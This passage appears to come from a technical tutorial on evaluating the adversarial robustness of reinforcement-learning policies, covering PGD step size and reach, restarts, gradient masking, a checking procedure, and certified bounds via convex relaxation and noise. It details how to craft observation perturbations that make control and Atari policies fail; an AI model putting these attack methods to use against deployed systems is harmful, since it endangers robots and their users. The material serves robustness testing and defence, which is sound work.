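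Liu and colleagues are an exception, because their maximum-cost and maximum-reward attacks follow the critic's raw gradient, with $\eta = 0.05$ for up to 200 steps. In their car tasks, where the radius is also 0.05, an input with a slope of 1 moves from the centre to the edge in a single step, while an input with a slope of 0.0001 moves only 0.001 in all 200 steps. Inputs with steep slopes therefore move almost as they would under a large sign step, and the rest leave most of their allowance unused. The attack loses little from this if a few inputs dominate, but it can lose more if many inputs have small slopes, because their effects add up.

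Their published listing also subtracts the gradient, which lowers the critic's value, although both attacks are supposed to raise it. The code evidently used the right sign, because in Car-Run the two maximising attacks each caused a cost of 184, while a separate attack that did minimise reward lowered it by 65 and caused no cost. Anyone who copies the minus sign could conclude that an unsafe policy is safe.

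Liu and colleagues mention the optimiser Adam as another way to run the search. Adam divides each gradient component by a running average of its size, so its first step is almost exactly $\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$. With $\eta = 0.05$, that step would equal the radius in the car tasks and be twice the radius of 0.025 in the drone and ant tasks. A step size chosen for raw gradients can therefore be far too large for Adam.

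### How far the steps can reach

A sign step moves each input by at most $\eta$, so $K$ steps move it by at most $K\eta$. In an $\ell_\infty$ ball, the edge is $\epsilon$ away from the centre, and the farthest point from an arbitrary start is $2\epsilon$ away. The search can reach every point of the ball only if:

$$K\eta \ge \epsilon \;\;\text{(from the centre)}, \qquad K\eta \ge 2\epsilon \;\;\text{(from an arbitrary start)}$$

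Zhang and colleagues' usual choice, $\eta = \epsilon/K$, meets the first condition exactly. SA-PPO, their robust version of PPO, takes ten steps of $\epsilon/10$, and SA-DDPG takes five of $\epsilon/5$. Because the steps total exactly $\epsilon$, an input whose first step goes the wrong way ends at $0.8\epsilon$ after ten steps and $0.6\epsilon$ after five.

With MAD, noise determines the direction of the first step, so when there are many inputs, about half of them start the wrong way. If the remaining steps all go the right way, the average input ends at $0.9\epsilon$ after ten steps and $0.8\epsilon$ after five. For a linear policy with one motor and many equally important inputs, the divergence grows with the square of that distance, so ten steps reach about 81% of the maximum and five steps reach about 64%.

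The two-input example shows the same loss with $K = 5$. Suppose the first step raises both inputs, although the second input should fall. The table shows the search at each of two step sizes.

| Step | Position, $\eta = 0.02$ | Divergence | Position, $\eta = 0.05$ | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.02, 0.02) | 0.003 | (0.05, 0.05) | 0.02 |
| 2 | (0.04, 0.00) | 0.03 | (0.10, 0.00) | 0.18 |
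| 3 | (0.06, −0.02) | 0.08 | (0.10, −0.05) | 0.25 |
| 4 | (0.08, −0.04) | 0.16 | (0.10, −0.10) | 0.32 |
| 5 | (0.10, −0.06) | 0.26 | (0.10, −0.10) | 0.32 |

With a step size of 0.02 ($\epsilon/K$), the search ends at 81% of the maximum. With a step size of 0.05, it reaches the maximum on the fourth step, and clipping keeps it there.

Random starts need even longer steps, and adding them to a search with $\eta = \epsilon/K$ can make it weaker. If the start is uniform over the ball, about half of the inputs begin on the opposite side of the centre from their best edge and cannot reach it in $K$ steps. The average input ends $0.75\epsilon$ from the centre towards that edge, which gives 56% of the maximum divergence for the same kind of linear policy.

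Mądry and colleagues' rule of thumb, $\eta = 2.5\epsilon/K$, solves this problem. The $K$ steps can cover a total distance of $2.5\epsilon$, which is $0.5\epsilon$ more than the width of the ball. With ten steps of $0.25\epsilon$, an input that starts at the centre can take three steps in the wrong direction and still reach the edge. The rule also suits 8-bit images, because more pixels finish exactly at the edge of the ball. At a radius of 1/255, that edge is a whole pixel level, so rounding does not change those pixels.

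In an $\ell_2$ ball with many inputs, a random start usually lies near the surface and almost at right angles to the best direction. Each step then moves the candidate along the surface, and the projection removes part of the movement. For a linear objective and a start exactly on the surface and at a right angle to the best direction, ten steps of $0.1\epsilon$ reach 75% of the maximum, and ten steps of $0.25\epsilon$ reach 98%.

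The reach rule is also worth checking whenever a larger ball does no more damage than a smaller one. If a tester uses ten steps of 0.1/255 for a radius of 1/255, then enlarges the radius to 15/255 without changing the size or number of steps, the search still covers only 1/255, a fifteenth of the new radius. Either this oversight or an effective defence would produce the pattern in Sun and colleagues' Freeway results, where the larger radius barely helped PGD.

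### When a step is too long

If the objective is linear, no step is too long, because clipping stops each input at the right edge. Trouble starts when the worst observation lies inside the ball. Suppose the corridor robot's range sensor may read anything from 0.95 m to 1.05 m, the true distance is 1.00 m, and the harm from a reading of $x$ metres is:

$$L(x) = 9 - \left(\frac{x - 1.03}{0.01}\right)^2$$

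The harm is 0 at the true reading, 9 at 1.03 m and 5 at 1.05 m. Perhaps the policy slows down when the corridor looks unusually wide, so the largest error is not the most harmful. The table shows the results of taking ten sign steps from the true reading.

| Step size (m) | Final reading (m) | Harm at the end | Highest harm on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.010 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.005, or $\epsilon/K$ | 1.030 | 9 | 9 |
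| 0.0125, or $2.5\epsilon/K$ | 1.025 | 8.75 | 8.75 |
| 0.05, or $\epsilon$ | 1.000 | 0 | 5 |

The longest step moves the reading to 1.05 m. The gradient there is negative, so the next step moves it back to 1.00 m, and the cycle repeats. The search ends at 1.05 m after nine steps but at the true observation, 1.00 m, after ten, so a tester who ran ten steps would record an attack that does nothing. If the result depends heavily on whether the number of steps $K$ is odd or even, the step is probably too long.

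The best step size therefore depends on how much the gradient changes direction within the ball. At a radius of 1/255, an image policy may be close to linear, so long steps do little harm. Reacher's radius of 1.5 standard deviations leaves much more room for local maxima and minima.

### Shrinking steps and momentum

A search can avoid guessing the step size by starting with long steps and shortening them when progress stops. In the simplest version, it halves the step and returns to the best candidate whenever a step fails to raise the objective. Starting with a step of 0.05 m, the corridor search finds harm of 5 at 1.05 m and then fails to improve on it. It halves the step and finds harm of 8.75 at 1.025 m. After two more failures it has cut the step to 0.00625 m, and its sixth step reaches 1.03125 m, where the harm is 8.98.

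Auto-PGD (APGD), which Croce and Hein designed for image classifiers, can shorten the step only at set checkpoints, so a temporary fall in the objective doesn't shorten it immediately. The user chooses the number of steps but no longer has to tune their size.

Momentum addresses a different problem, which is a gradient that keeps changing sign. The search accumulates the normalised gradients in a running total $m$ and steps along its sign:

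$$m \leftarrow \mu m + \frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert_1}, \qquad x \leftarrow \mathrm{proj}\big(x + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(m)\big)$$

Suppose one pixel's normalised gradient alternates between 0.3 and −0.1 because other pixels keep moving. Plain sign steps alternately raise and lower the pixel, so after ten steps it is back where it began. With $\mu = 0.9$, the running total is 0.3, 0.17, 0.45, 0.31 and so on. It never turns negative, so the pixel rises at every step, consistent with its positive average gradient.

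The disadvantage of momentum is overshooting. In the corridor example with steps of 0.0125 m, a momentum of 0.9 carries the reading past the peak to 1.05 m before it turns back. Korkmaz proposed momentum variants for attacks on policies in 2020. They are most likely to help on images, where thousands of pixels change together, and least likely on a robot with a handful of inputs.

### Keeping the best candidate and stopping early

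Zhang and colleagues' and Liu and colleagues' listings return the last candidate, but it is safer to return the best one. The search already evaluates the objective at each candidate when it computes the gradient, so it only needs to store the best value and its observation, and run one extra forward pass for the last candidate. In the corridor example with the longest step, returning the best candidate raises the result from 0 to 5. When a program runs the search for many states at once, it should keep the best candidate for each state separately, because the step with the best average may be poor for some states.

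The tester should judge which observation is best by the quantity they care about, even if the search uses the gradient of a smoother one. For example, a search on a DQN can use gradient ascent on the cross-entropy but check the chosen action at every step, since a higher cross-entropy does not guarantee a different action.

Liu and colleagues also stop the search early, when a single step changes both the critic's value and the observation by less than fixed thresholds. This saves time once the search reaches a maximum, but raw gradients also produce tiny steps where the objective is nearly flat, so the search can stop there before finding a harmful observation. With sign steps, the rule stops the search only when clipping keeps every input from moving or the gradient is exactly zero. Liu and colleagues apply the same test to MAD, so their version needs a critic even though MAD itself does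 not.

### How many steps policies have needed

Published attacks on policies use very different numbers of steps. In 2025, Duan and colleagues ran each search for 50 or 100 steps, while Sun and colleagues timed PGD with ten. Liu and colleagues used 60 steps for MAD and 200 for their critic attacks, though they report that the critic attacks converge within a few iterations. Zhang and colleagues state that ten steps are enough for the inner search when training PPO and DDPG policies, although they list five in their settings for SA-DDPG.

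Zhang and colleagues tested longer searches most directly, by attacking their most robust Atari policies with ten steps and again with 50. These were SA-DQN policies trained with convex relaxation, which also provides certificates. Each score is an average over 50 episodes.

| Game | No attack | 10 steps | 50 steps | Certified actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 100% |
| Freeway | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 100% |
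| BankHeist | 1,235 | 1,232 | 1,235 | 98.4% |
| RoadRunner | 44,638 | 44,732 | 44,678 | 47.5% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the longer search doesn't lower the reward further. But it couldn't have lowered the reward in Pong or Freeway, because every action there has a certificate, and the reward had almost as little room to fall in BankHeist. Only the RoadRunner results can show whether more steps help, and scores in that game vary so much between episodes that a real drop of 3,000 points, or 7%, could easily go unnoticed.

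If the step size followed their usual rule, the 50-step search had the same total reach as the ten-step one. The extra steps made the path finer and reduced the distance lost to one wrong step from $0.2\epsilon$ to $0.04\epsilon$, but the search still could not cross the ball.

The SA-DQN policies trained with PGD would have been a more informative choice, because they have no certificates and lose points under attack. Ten steps cut their scores from 33.9 to 23.7 in Freeway, from 1,245 to 1,006 in BankHeist and from 34,032 to 20,402 in RoadRunner. More steps might well have lowered these scores further, but Zhang and colleagues report only the ten-step results. The undefended DQN could not show the effect of more steps in Pong or Freeway either, because ten steps already reduced its score to the minimum.

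Scores from searches of different lengths are hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues compared their SA-DQN policies with those of Fischer and colleagues, who trained a policy to imitate another one robustly and tested it with only four steps. In Freeway, the imitation policy scored 32.5 under attack, while SA-DQN scored 30.0 with either ten or 50 steps. The imitation policy also scored more without an attack, 32.9 against 30.0, so it may play better. But the four-step search may also have missed perturbations that a longer one would have found.

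### A single step against many

FGSM is the case $K = 1$ and $\eta = \epsilon$. Its single step is just long enough to reach the boundary of the ball from the centre, and it lands on a corner unless some inputs have zero gradient. It therefore finds the worst observation if the objective is linear. In the corridor example it returns 1.05 m, where the harm is 5, because the one gradient it computes doesn't show that the harm peaks at 1.03 m.

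Several steps should do better than one on curved objectives, and Zhang and colleagues call single-step FGSM attacks weak. Direct comparisons on policies are less clear. Pattanaik and colleagues' attack beat FGSM, but it also computed only one gradient, and its advantage may have come from checking each candidate's value.

Results on adversarially trained policies also suggest that the strength of the test attack matters. Zhang and colleagues note that Behzadan and Munir raised a DQN's Pong score under attack from −21 to −5 by attacking it during training. When Zhang and colleagues trained their own DQN with attacks on half of the frames, it still scored −21 under ten-step PGD. The two experiments differ in more than the attack, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the number of steps. Still, a defence tested only against one-step attacks needs a stronger test, as Kos and Song acknowledged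 of their own defence.

### Restarts

More steps improve the search around one starting point but rarely move it from a low local maximum to a higher one elsewhere in the ball. A restart runs the search again from a new random point, and the tester keeps the best result. If one search finds the global maximum with probability $p$, then $R$ independent searches all miss it with probability $(1-p)^R$.

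In the nonlinear example from the previous section, where about half of the searches find the higher peak, five searches all miss it only 3% of the time. If $p$ is 10%, ten restarts all miss it 35% of the time, and bringing that below 5% takes 29 restarts. In practice we do not know $p$. If many restarts keep finding the same best value, there may be no higher peak, or there may be one that few starting points lead to.

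Suppose a tester can compute 100 gradients per state. One search of 100 steps can use fine steps, while ten searches of ten steps explore more of the ball. With $p = 10\%$, the ten searches have a 65% chance of finding the highest peak, compared with 10% for the single search, provided that ten steps are enough to climb it. But to satisfy the reach rule from any start, each of the ten steps must cover at least $0.2\epsilon$, which may be too coarse for a narrow peak. A policy that is strongly curved within the ball needs both restarts and short final steps, but few restarts are enough if it is nearly linear.

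Restarts are useful only if they begin from different points. A critic attack that always begins at the true observation and adds no noise follows the same path every time. For a DQN, running a separate targeted search for each action also makes the searches move in different directions.

When a critic scores the candidates, more restarts can increase the estimated damage while reducing the real damage. Each additional search is another chance to find an observation whose action the critic scores far too low, and keeping the lowest estimate favours such errors. The penalty in Robust Sarsa makes this less likely by smoothing the critic. The tester can check for the problem by comparing the reward the agent actually earns with different numbers of restarts.

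### The cost of one decision

Each step needs a forward and a backward pass through the policy, and a critic attack adds the same passes through the critic. $R$ restarts of $K$ steps therefore need $RK$ pairs of passes through each network per decision. The steps must run one after another, because each gradient is computed at the point the previous step reached, but the restarts can run in parallel as a batch. On hardware with spare capacity, ten restarts may take little longer than one, while ten times as many steps take about ten times as long.

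The time a search takes depends heavily on the size of the network. Zhang and colleagues' PPO policies have two hidden layers of 64 units, so one forward pass for Hopper takes about 5,000 multiplications. Their Atari network has three convolutional layers followed by two branches of 512 units, and a forward pass takes about 8.5 million. A backward pass to the observation takes roughly as many multiplications as a forward pass, so a ten-step search takes about 100,000 for Hopper and 170 million for Atari. A processor that performs ten billion multiplications a second would take 0.01 milliseconds for Hopper and 17 milliseconds for Atari. For networks as small as Hopper's, the software's fixed overhead for each step will usually take longer than the arithmetic.

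Liu and colleagues report that their critic attacks converge within 10 milliseconds. They ran their experiments on a server's CPUs, using policy and critic networks with two hidden layers of 128 or 256 units. The attacks must converge in a few iterations, because running all 200 permitted steps in 10 milliseconds would require each step to take at most 0.05 milliseconds. For images, Sun and colleagues measured about 20 milliseconds for ten steps of PGD.

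Whether this is fast enough for a real-time attack depends on how often the agent acts. Atari agents usually choose an action every fourth frame at 60 frames a second, which leaves 67 milliseconds per decision, easily enough for ten steps of PGD. The standard Ant simulation allows 50 milliseconds per action, but Hopper allows only 8, so an attack that needs the full 10 milliseconds would be too late if Hopper were a physical robot. The attacker also has to intercept the observation and deliver the altered one within the same interval.

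An attacker who is short of time can reuse earlier perturbations, as Kos and Song did by keeping each Pong perturbation for ten frames. A more flexible method starts each search from the previous perturbation, added to the new observation. This starting point always lies in the new $\ell_\infty$ ball, though it may fall outside the inputs' valid range, and it is already close to a good answer if the scene changes slowly. Taking one gradient step per decision then amounts to a longer search spread over several decisions. However, when the harmful direction reverses, an input's perturbation may have to change by as much as $2\epsilon$, and the attack is weak until it does.

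Attacking only at critical moments lowers the average computation, but the attacker still has to finish the search on time at each of those moments and evaluate the critic at every time step to recognise them.

A tester in simulation can pause the simulator, so the search doesn't have to finish before the policy's next decision is due. At 10 milliseconds per search, an episode of 1,000 decisions takes ten seconds longer, and 50 episodes take a little over eight minutes longer. Running ten restarts one after another brings the added time to just under an hour and a half. A policy that withstands only the searches an attacker can finish in real time may be safe with today's hardware, but the same attack could defeat it on a faster processor.

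## Checking whether the search found the worst state

A search can run without errors and still miss the worst observation by a wide margin. InvertedPendulum is a clear example. In this task, a cart moves back and forth to keep a pole upright and earns 1 point per step for up to 1,000 steps. Zhang and colleagues attacked several DDPG policies on this task, changing each of the four inputs by up to 0.3 standard deviations. The table gives average rewards over 50 episodes for an undefended policy and for two versions of SA-DDPG, which differ in how training approximated the inner maximisation.

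| Attack | Undefended | SA-DDPG, SGLD | SA-DDPG, convex relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Random | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Critic | 1,000 | 423 | 1,000 |
| MAD | 1,000 | 733 | 1,000 |
| RS | 92 | 832 | 1,000 |
| RS and MAD mixed | 1,000 | 724 | 1,000 |

RS made the pole fall after about 92 steps in almost every episode, but without that attack a tester would have called the undefended policy perfectly robust. RS without its smoothness penalty also left the score at 1,000, as did the mixture of RS and MAD. A mixture with all its weight on RS is the same attack as RS, so Zhang and colleagues evidently did not try that weighting.

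Always using RS would not solve the problem. Against the policy trained with SGLD, RS did the least damage of the four gradient attacks, and the ordinary critic attack did the most.

Zhang and colleagues don't explain the pattern, but it probably arises because the cart has only one motor. An attack can push the motor command up or down, and MAD picks whichever change is larger. If the pole leans to the right, the cart has to move right to get back under it. A command that is too strong may only overcorrect, while one that is too weak lets the pole fall. A critic can learn this difference only from failures, and a policy that never drops the pole provides hardly any. The RS critic also learned from this policy's clean episodes, so even 92 may not be the lowest score an adversary could cause.

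### What a failed attack proves

Projected gradient ascent can miss the worst observation in the ball because a neural network policy doesn't guarantee that the objective is concave in the observation. With a concave objective, ascent with suitable step sizes would reach the maximum from any starting point in the ball. Near the true observation, the MAD objective is instead convex, so it can have a separate local maximum at many corners of an $\ell_\infty$ ball.

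The harm $L(\hat{s}_K)$ that a search finds after $K$ steps is therefore only a lower bound on the greatest possible harm. A different kind of calculation can give an upper bound $U(s)$, and the true value lies between the two:

$$L(\hat{s}_K) \;\le\; \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} L(\hat{s}) \;\le\; U(s)$$

A successful attack proves that a harmful observation exists, and anyone can confirm the result by feeding that observation to the policy again. If an attack fails, a harmful observation may still exist, because the attack tried only one search with one objective and one group of settings. Apart from random variation between episodes, the average reward under any attack is an upper bound on the reward under the worst adversary. Zhang and colleagues therefore judge each policy by its lowest score over all the attacks.

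### Gradient masking

Gradient masking is a failure in which the gradients give the search no useful direction, so a vulnerable network looks robust. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences for image classifiers from a single conference, all of which claimed to withstand attackers with full access to the network. Seven relied on masking of this kind. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) sets out the three types that they distinguished, and each can occur in a policy:

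- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because some part of the computation has no usable derivative. A policy that rounds its inputs to whole pixel levels is an example, since rounding is flat almost everywhere and its derivative there is zero.
- Stochastic gradients change from one evaluation to the next because the defence is random. A policy that adds noise to every observation gives a slightly different gradient each time.
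- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from defences that evaluate a network many times in a row. If each of 20 passes halves the gradient, about a millionth of it is left at the end.

Each type has a standard remedy. For rounding, the attack uses the rounded value in the forward pass but computes the gradient as if there were no rounding. For randomness, it averages the gradient over many draws of the noise. *Breaking the Barrier* (2024) trains DQN agents that smooth their decisions with noise, and tests them with versions of PGD and another attack built for smoothed agents. Defences that clean the observation with a diffusion model combine randomness with repeated evaluation. One example is the DP-DQN policy, which lost barely any more points when the PGD radius grew fifteenfold. Because ordinary PGD doesn't account for this combination, a flat result under it is weak evidence that these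 defences are robust.

Masking can occur without a deliberate defence. A DDPG policy usually ends in the function $\tanh$, which maps the last layer's output $z$ to the range from −1 to 1. The derivative is 1 at $z = 0$ but only 0.00018 at $z = 5$. At $z = 10$, 32-bit arithmetic rounds $\tanh(z)$ to exactly 1, so the usual formula for the derivative, $1 - \tanh^2(z)$, gives exactly 0. Sign steps still work when the gradient is tiny, but not when it is zero. A tester can avoid this problem by attacking $z$ instead of $\tanh(z)$. A layer whose units all output zero causes the same problem, and the search then has to start from a different point.

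Reinforcement learning itself may also cause masking. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) trained image classifiers with reinforcement learning instead of supervised learning. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under PGD from about 5% to 56%. Nearly all of the gain disappeared under APGD with a cross-entropy loss, where accuracy was 16.71% for reinforcement learning and 15.42% for supervised learning. When adversarial training was added, the gap under the same attack was larger, at 36.27% against 21.77%. The size of the effect may differ for policies, since these networks only classify images, but the result is still a good reason to distrust plain PGD on a network trained by reward.

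### Local maxima

Even with accurate gradients, the search can also end at a local maximum that isn't the highest. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, studied defences that need little computation and change how a classifier's raw outputs behave. One of them, logit squeezing, keeps those outputs small. The defences created many local maxima in the loss surface around each image.

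The next table gives the accuracy of three networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, under increasingly thorough attacks. Each pixel could change by up to 76.5 levels out of 255. SPSA is a search that estimates the slope of the loss by comparing its values at randomly displaced points, without computing a gradient.

| Attack | No defence | Logit squeezing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
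| PGD, 40 steps of 2.55 | 0.0% | 70.6% | 95.2% |
| SPSA, 200 steps | 0.0% | 54.1% | 92.9% |
| PGD, 200 steps of 50 | 0.0% | 39.0% | 92.7% |
| PGD, 200 steps of 50, 10,000 restarts | 0.0% | 5.0% | 88.0% |

The reach rule explains part of the first result. Forty steps of 2.55 cover 102 levels, which is enough to get from the centre of the ball to its edge but not across its full width of 153. Longer steps removed that limit, and restarts then lowered the accuracy from 39.0% to 5.0%. For some images, only a small share of the 10,000 starting points led to a successful attack.

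With adversarial training, accuracy fell only 7 points under the same attack, so thorough attacks do not break every network. However, 88.0% is still an upper bound on the true accuracy under attack. The attack also takes two million gradients per image (10,000 restarts of 200 steps). A policy makes about a thousand decisions in an episode, so few testers would have enough compute to run the attack on every decision. They can run it on a random sample of states instead.

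### A checking procedure

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) turned much of this experience into automatic tests for classifiers. The steps below adapt these tests to policies and add comparisons that use the agent's reward.

1. **Check the gradient.** Compute it for a sample of states, slightly away from the true observation, and look for zeros and error values. Then check how stable the objective is. Pintor and colleagues evaluate it at 100 random points within a distance of 0.001 and flag the input if the average change is 10% or more. That percentage has no meaning for MAD at the true observation, where the objective is zero, so the test has to use another centre.

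2. **Plot the best objective so far against the number of steps.** Pintor and colleagues treat a search as unfinished if its last ten steps contributed at least 1% of the total improvement. A ten-step search that makes any progress always fails this test, because its last ten steps are the whole search. Continue until the curve is flat. Also confirm that the program returns the best candidate, since they found that PGD in four widely used attack libraries returned the last one.

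3. **Vary the step size and the number of restarts.** Defaults deserve suspicion even in recent software. *RoAd-RL* (2026), a library for testing the robustness of policies, runs PGD with ten steps of $\epsilon/10$ and an optional random start. With the random start switched on, those steps are too short for the reach rule.

4. **Change the objective.** Use at least one objective based on the change in action and one based on a critic, and train more than one critic. For a policy with a single motor, also run one attack that always raises the command and one that always lowers it, since neither needs a critic. An adversary that learns over whole episodes can find further damage that no single-step objective measures.

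5. **Compare with searches that use no gradient.** Random perturbations should not do more damage than a gradient attack in the same ball. In Hopper, they lowered the average reward of an SA-PPO policy trained with SGLD from 3,523 to 3,080, while minimising $V(\hat{s})$ left it at 3,666. The gradient attack was clearly pursuing the wrong goal.

6. **Raise the radius until the policy fails.** With no limit except the valid range of the inputs, the search should be able to produce any action that the policy normally uses. If it can't, the search is broken.

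7. **Calculate an upper bound on the harm.** If it is close to the harm that the attack found, the search has nearly solved the problem.

The comparison without gradients is especially informative when the observation has few inputs. InvertedPendulum has four, so a grid of 11 values per input covers the ball with 14,641 observations. The DDPG network has hidden layers of 400 and 300 units and needs about 122,000 multiplications per observation, so at ten billion multiplications a second, the whole grid takes about 0.2 seconds per decision. The tester then knows almost exactly which motor commands an adversary can produce, unless the policy changes sharply between grid points. A grid is infeasible for Humanoid, which has 376 inputs.

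For larger observations, the tester can run SPSA or transfer perturbations from another policy. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) treats it as a strong sign of masking when such black-box attacks succeed where white-box attacks fail. In Mosbach and colleagues' tests, SPSA beat the default PGD on logit squeezing by 16.5 points, a clear warning. But SPSA still left the network with 54.1% accuracy, far above the 5.0% it finally kept. SPSA also beat the default PGD on the adversarially trained network, by 2.3 points, so a small gap may only mean that the default settings are poor.

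Raising the radius can also give an ambiguous result. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* (2022) took SA-DQN policies trained with convex relaxation at a radius of 1/255 and attacked them at much larger radii. Under 30-step PGD, the RoadRunner score fell from 45,870 to 985 at 5/255 and to 0 at 10/255, so the search worked there. In Freeway, the score fell from 30.0 to 19.3 at 5/255, stayed at 19.3 at 10/255 and was 20.0 at 15/255. The policy may have settled into a fixed behaviour that still gets across the road about 20 times, or the search may have stopped finding worse observations. An unlimited search on a few states would help tell which.

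A policy can pass all the tests for masking and still be vulnerable. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticise the practice of checking for five common signs of masking and treating their absence as proof that there is none. The signs miss some cases, especially with defences that add random noise inside the network. Pintor and colleagues give the same caution about their own indicators, which detect only known failures.

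### Bounding the harm from above

Convex relaxation avoids missing observations, as a search can, by calculating a range that must contain the network's output for every observation in the ball. The simplest version, interval bound propagation, passes a lowest and a highest value through each layer.

Take a policy with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which are both 0 in the true observation and may vary by 0.1 in either direction. It has one hidden layer with two units:

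$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 + 0.1), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2 + 0.2)$$

Let the Q-value margin between the second-best action and the preferred one be $m = h_1 - h_2 - 0.2$. The margin is −0.3 at the true observation, and the policy changes its action only if $m$ becomes positive. The interval calculation has three steps:

1. The sum inside $h_1$ lies between −0.1 and 0.3, and the sum inside $h_2$ lies between 0 and 0.4.
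2. Replacing negative values with 0 leaves $h_1$ between 0 and 0.3 and $h_2$ between 0 and 0.4.
3. The margin is highest when $h_1$ is highest and $h_2$ is lowest, so $m \le 0.3 - 0 - 0.2 = 0.1$.

This bound is positive, so it doesn't rule out a change of action. But the true maximum is −0.1, at $x_2 = 0.1$, so no observation in the ball changes the action. The bound is too loose because the interval method treats the two units separately, even though both depend on $x_1$. It combines $h_1 = 0.3$, which requires $x_1 = 0.1$, with $h_2 = 0$, which requires $x_1 = -0.1$.

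A tighter method keeps the formulas in terms of $x_1$ and $x_2$. The graph of $\max(0, z)$ has a corner at 0. Between $z = -0.1$ and $z = 0.3$, it never rises above the straight line joining its two endpoints, which gives $h_1 \le 0.75\,(x_1 + x_2 + 0.2)$. The sum inside $h_2$ is never negative, so $h_2 = x_1 - x_2 + 0.2$ exactly. Together they give:

$$m \;\le\; -0.25\,x_1 + 1.75\,x_2 - 0.25 \;\le\; 0.025 + 0.175 - 0.25 \;=\; -0.05$$

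The bound is now negative, which proves the action stays the same throughout the ball. The method is a relaxation because it lets $h_1$ be any value between the bent graph and the straight line, including values the network cannot produce. The relaxation is convex because that region is a triangle, whereas the bent graph alone is not convex.

Zhang and colleagues used a method that combines both kinds of calculation. An efficient implementation takes about three times as long as a forward pass, which is less time than a ten-step attack takes. The main disadvantage is that the slack in the bound grows with each layer, so the bound is usually useless for a deep network that wasn't trained for tight bounds.

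### Certified actions in Atari

An action has a certificate if the upper bound on the margin is at most zero for every alternative action. The certification rate is the share of actions in an episode that have a certificate. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the SA-DQN policies trained with relaxation had rates ranging from 47.5% in RoadRunner to 100% in Pong and Freeway. The SA-DQN policies trained with PGD had a rate of 0% in every game.

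In Pong, the relaxation-trained and PGD-trained policies both kept all 21 points under ten-step PGD, but the evidence of robustness is much stronger for the relaxation-trained policy. No perturbation in the ball changes any of its actions in the tested episodes. For the PGD-trained policy, we know only that one attack failed. Neither the attack nor the bound shows whether any of its states is robust, so the policy might be fully robust or might lose to a better search.

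A rate of 0% is not evidence of weakness either. Unlike training with PGD, training with relaxation adjusts the network until its bounds are tight. The undefended DQN policies also have a rate of 0%, although ten-step PGD does ruin their scores.

In RoadRunner, 52.5% of the relaxation-trained policy's actions have no certificate, so the evidence for its robustness still comes partly from attacks. Longer steps, restarts and a margin loss would be worth trying on this policy, mainly in the uncertified states.

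### From certified actions to certified reward

If every action in an episode is certified, the total reward is too, because the attacked agent takes the same actions as it would without the attack, passes through the same states and collects the same rewards. Zhang and colleagues note that this guarantee covers only the starting conditions they tested. Pong begins from a random position, and testing every possible one is infeasible.

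The calculation becomes impractical with even a few uncertified actions. If an episode has $n$ uncertified states and the adversary can cause any of $m$ actions in each, the tester has to follow $m^n$ trajectories to find the lowest possible reward. With 1,000 decisions and BankHeist's rate of 98.4%, there are 16 uncertified states, and two possible actions in each give 65,536 trajectories. At RoadRunner's rate, there are 525 uncertified states and about $10^{158}$ trajectories. Zhang and colleagues print the formula as $n^m$, which would give only 275,625 for RoadRunner and make the task look feasible. The real count may be even larger than $m^n$, because a changed action leads to new states that may be uncertified too.

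Motor commands are continuous, so almost any perturbation changes them a little. For policies that output them, the relaxation bounds how far each command can move. Commands run from −1 to 1, and training with the relaxation reduced the average width of their possible range from 1.448 to 0.025 in Hopper, but only from 0.992 to 0.787 in InvertedPendulum. The real improvement may be larger, because Zhang and colleagues used a tighter bounding method for the undefended policies than for their own.

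These bounds are a poor predictor of how much reward the policy loses under attack. In InvertedPendulum, a range of 0.787 covers 39% of the scale, but none of the five attacks reduced the reward. In Hopper, the range covers only about 1% of the scale, yet the strongest attack cut the reward from 3,128 to 1,202. The width is an average and may be much greater in a few critical states. A small error at the wrong moment can also make a hopping robot fall, and the bound does not account for the robot's dynamics.

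The general bound on lost value is too loose to help here. For SA-PPO in Walker2d, relaxation limits the KL divergence to 0.098 on average, compared with 31.56 for the undefended policy. For Gaussian policies with a fixed covariance, a KL divergence of 0.098 corresponds to a total variation of about 18%. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is useful only when the total variation is below about 1%.

### Reward certificates for noisy policies

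Another approach certifies the reward directly by changing the policy. The agent adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every observation before choosing an action. If an adversary then shifts one observation by a distance $\epsilon$, the noisy observations before and after the shift have overlapping distributions, with a total variation of:

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\epsilon}{2\sigma}\right) - 1$$

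Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below $z$. With $\sigma = 0.2$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the total variation is about 20%. If an episode's total reward always lies between 0 and 200, the shift can lower the average total reward by at most 40 points. The argument doesn't depend on how the policy or the environment works internally, so it holds even with masking or complicated dynamics.

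Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extend this kind of certificate to agents that should avoid bad outcomes as well as earn a high average. They replace the average of the total reward $G$ with an exponential utility:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta G}\right], \qquad \beta < 0$$

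If $G$ is 0 or 10 with equal probability and $\beta = -0.4$, the utility is about 1.7, while the average is 5. A more negative $\beta$ gives the worst episodes more weight.

One method finds the lowest utility over all distributions of episodes within a certain divergence of the unattacked one, a set that includes every distribution the adversary can cause. It does this by convex optimisation over two variables, using simulated episodes. A larger second batch of episodes then gives a bound on that utility that holds with 99% confidence.

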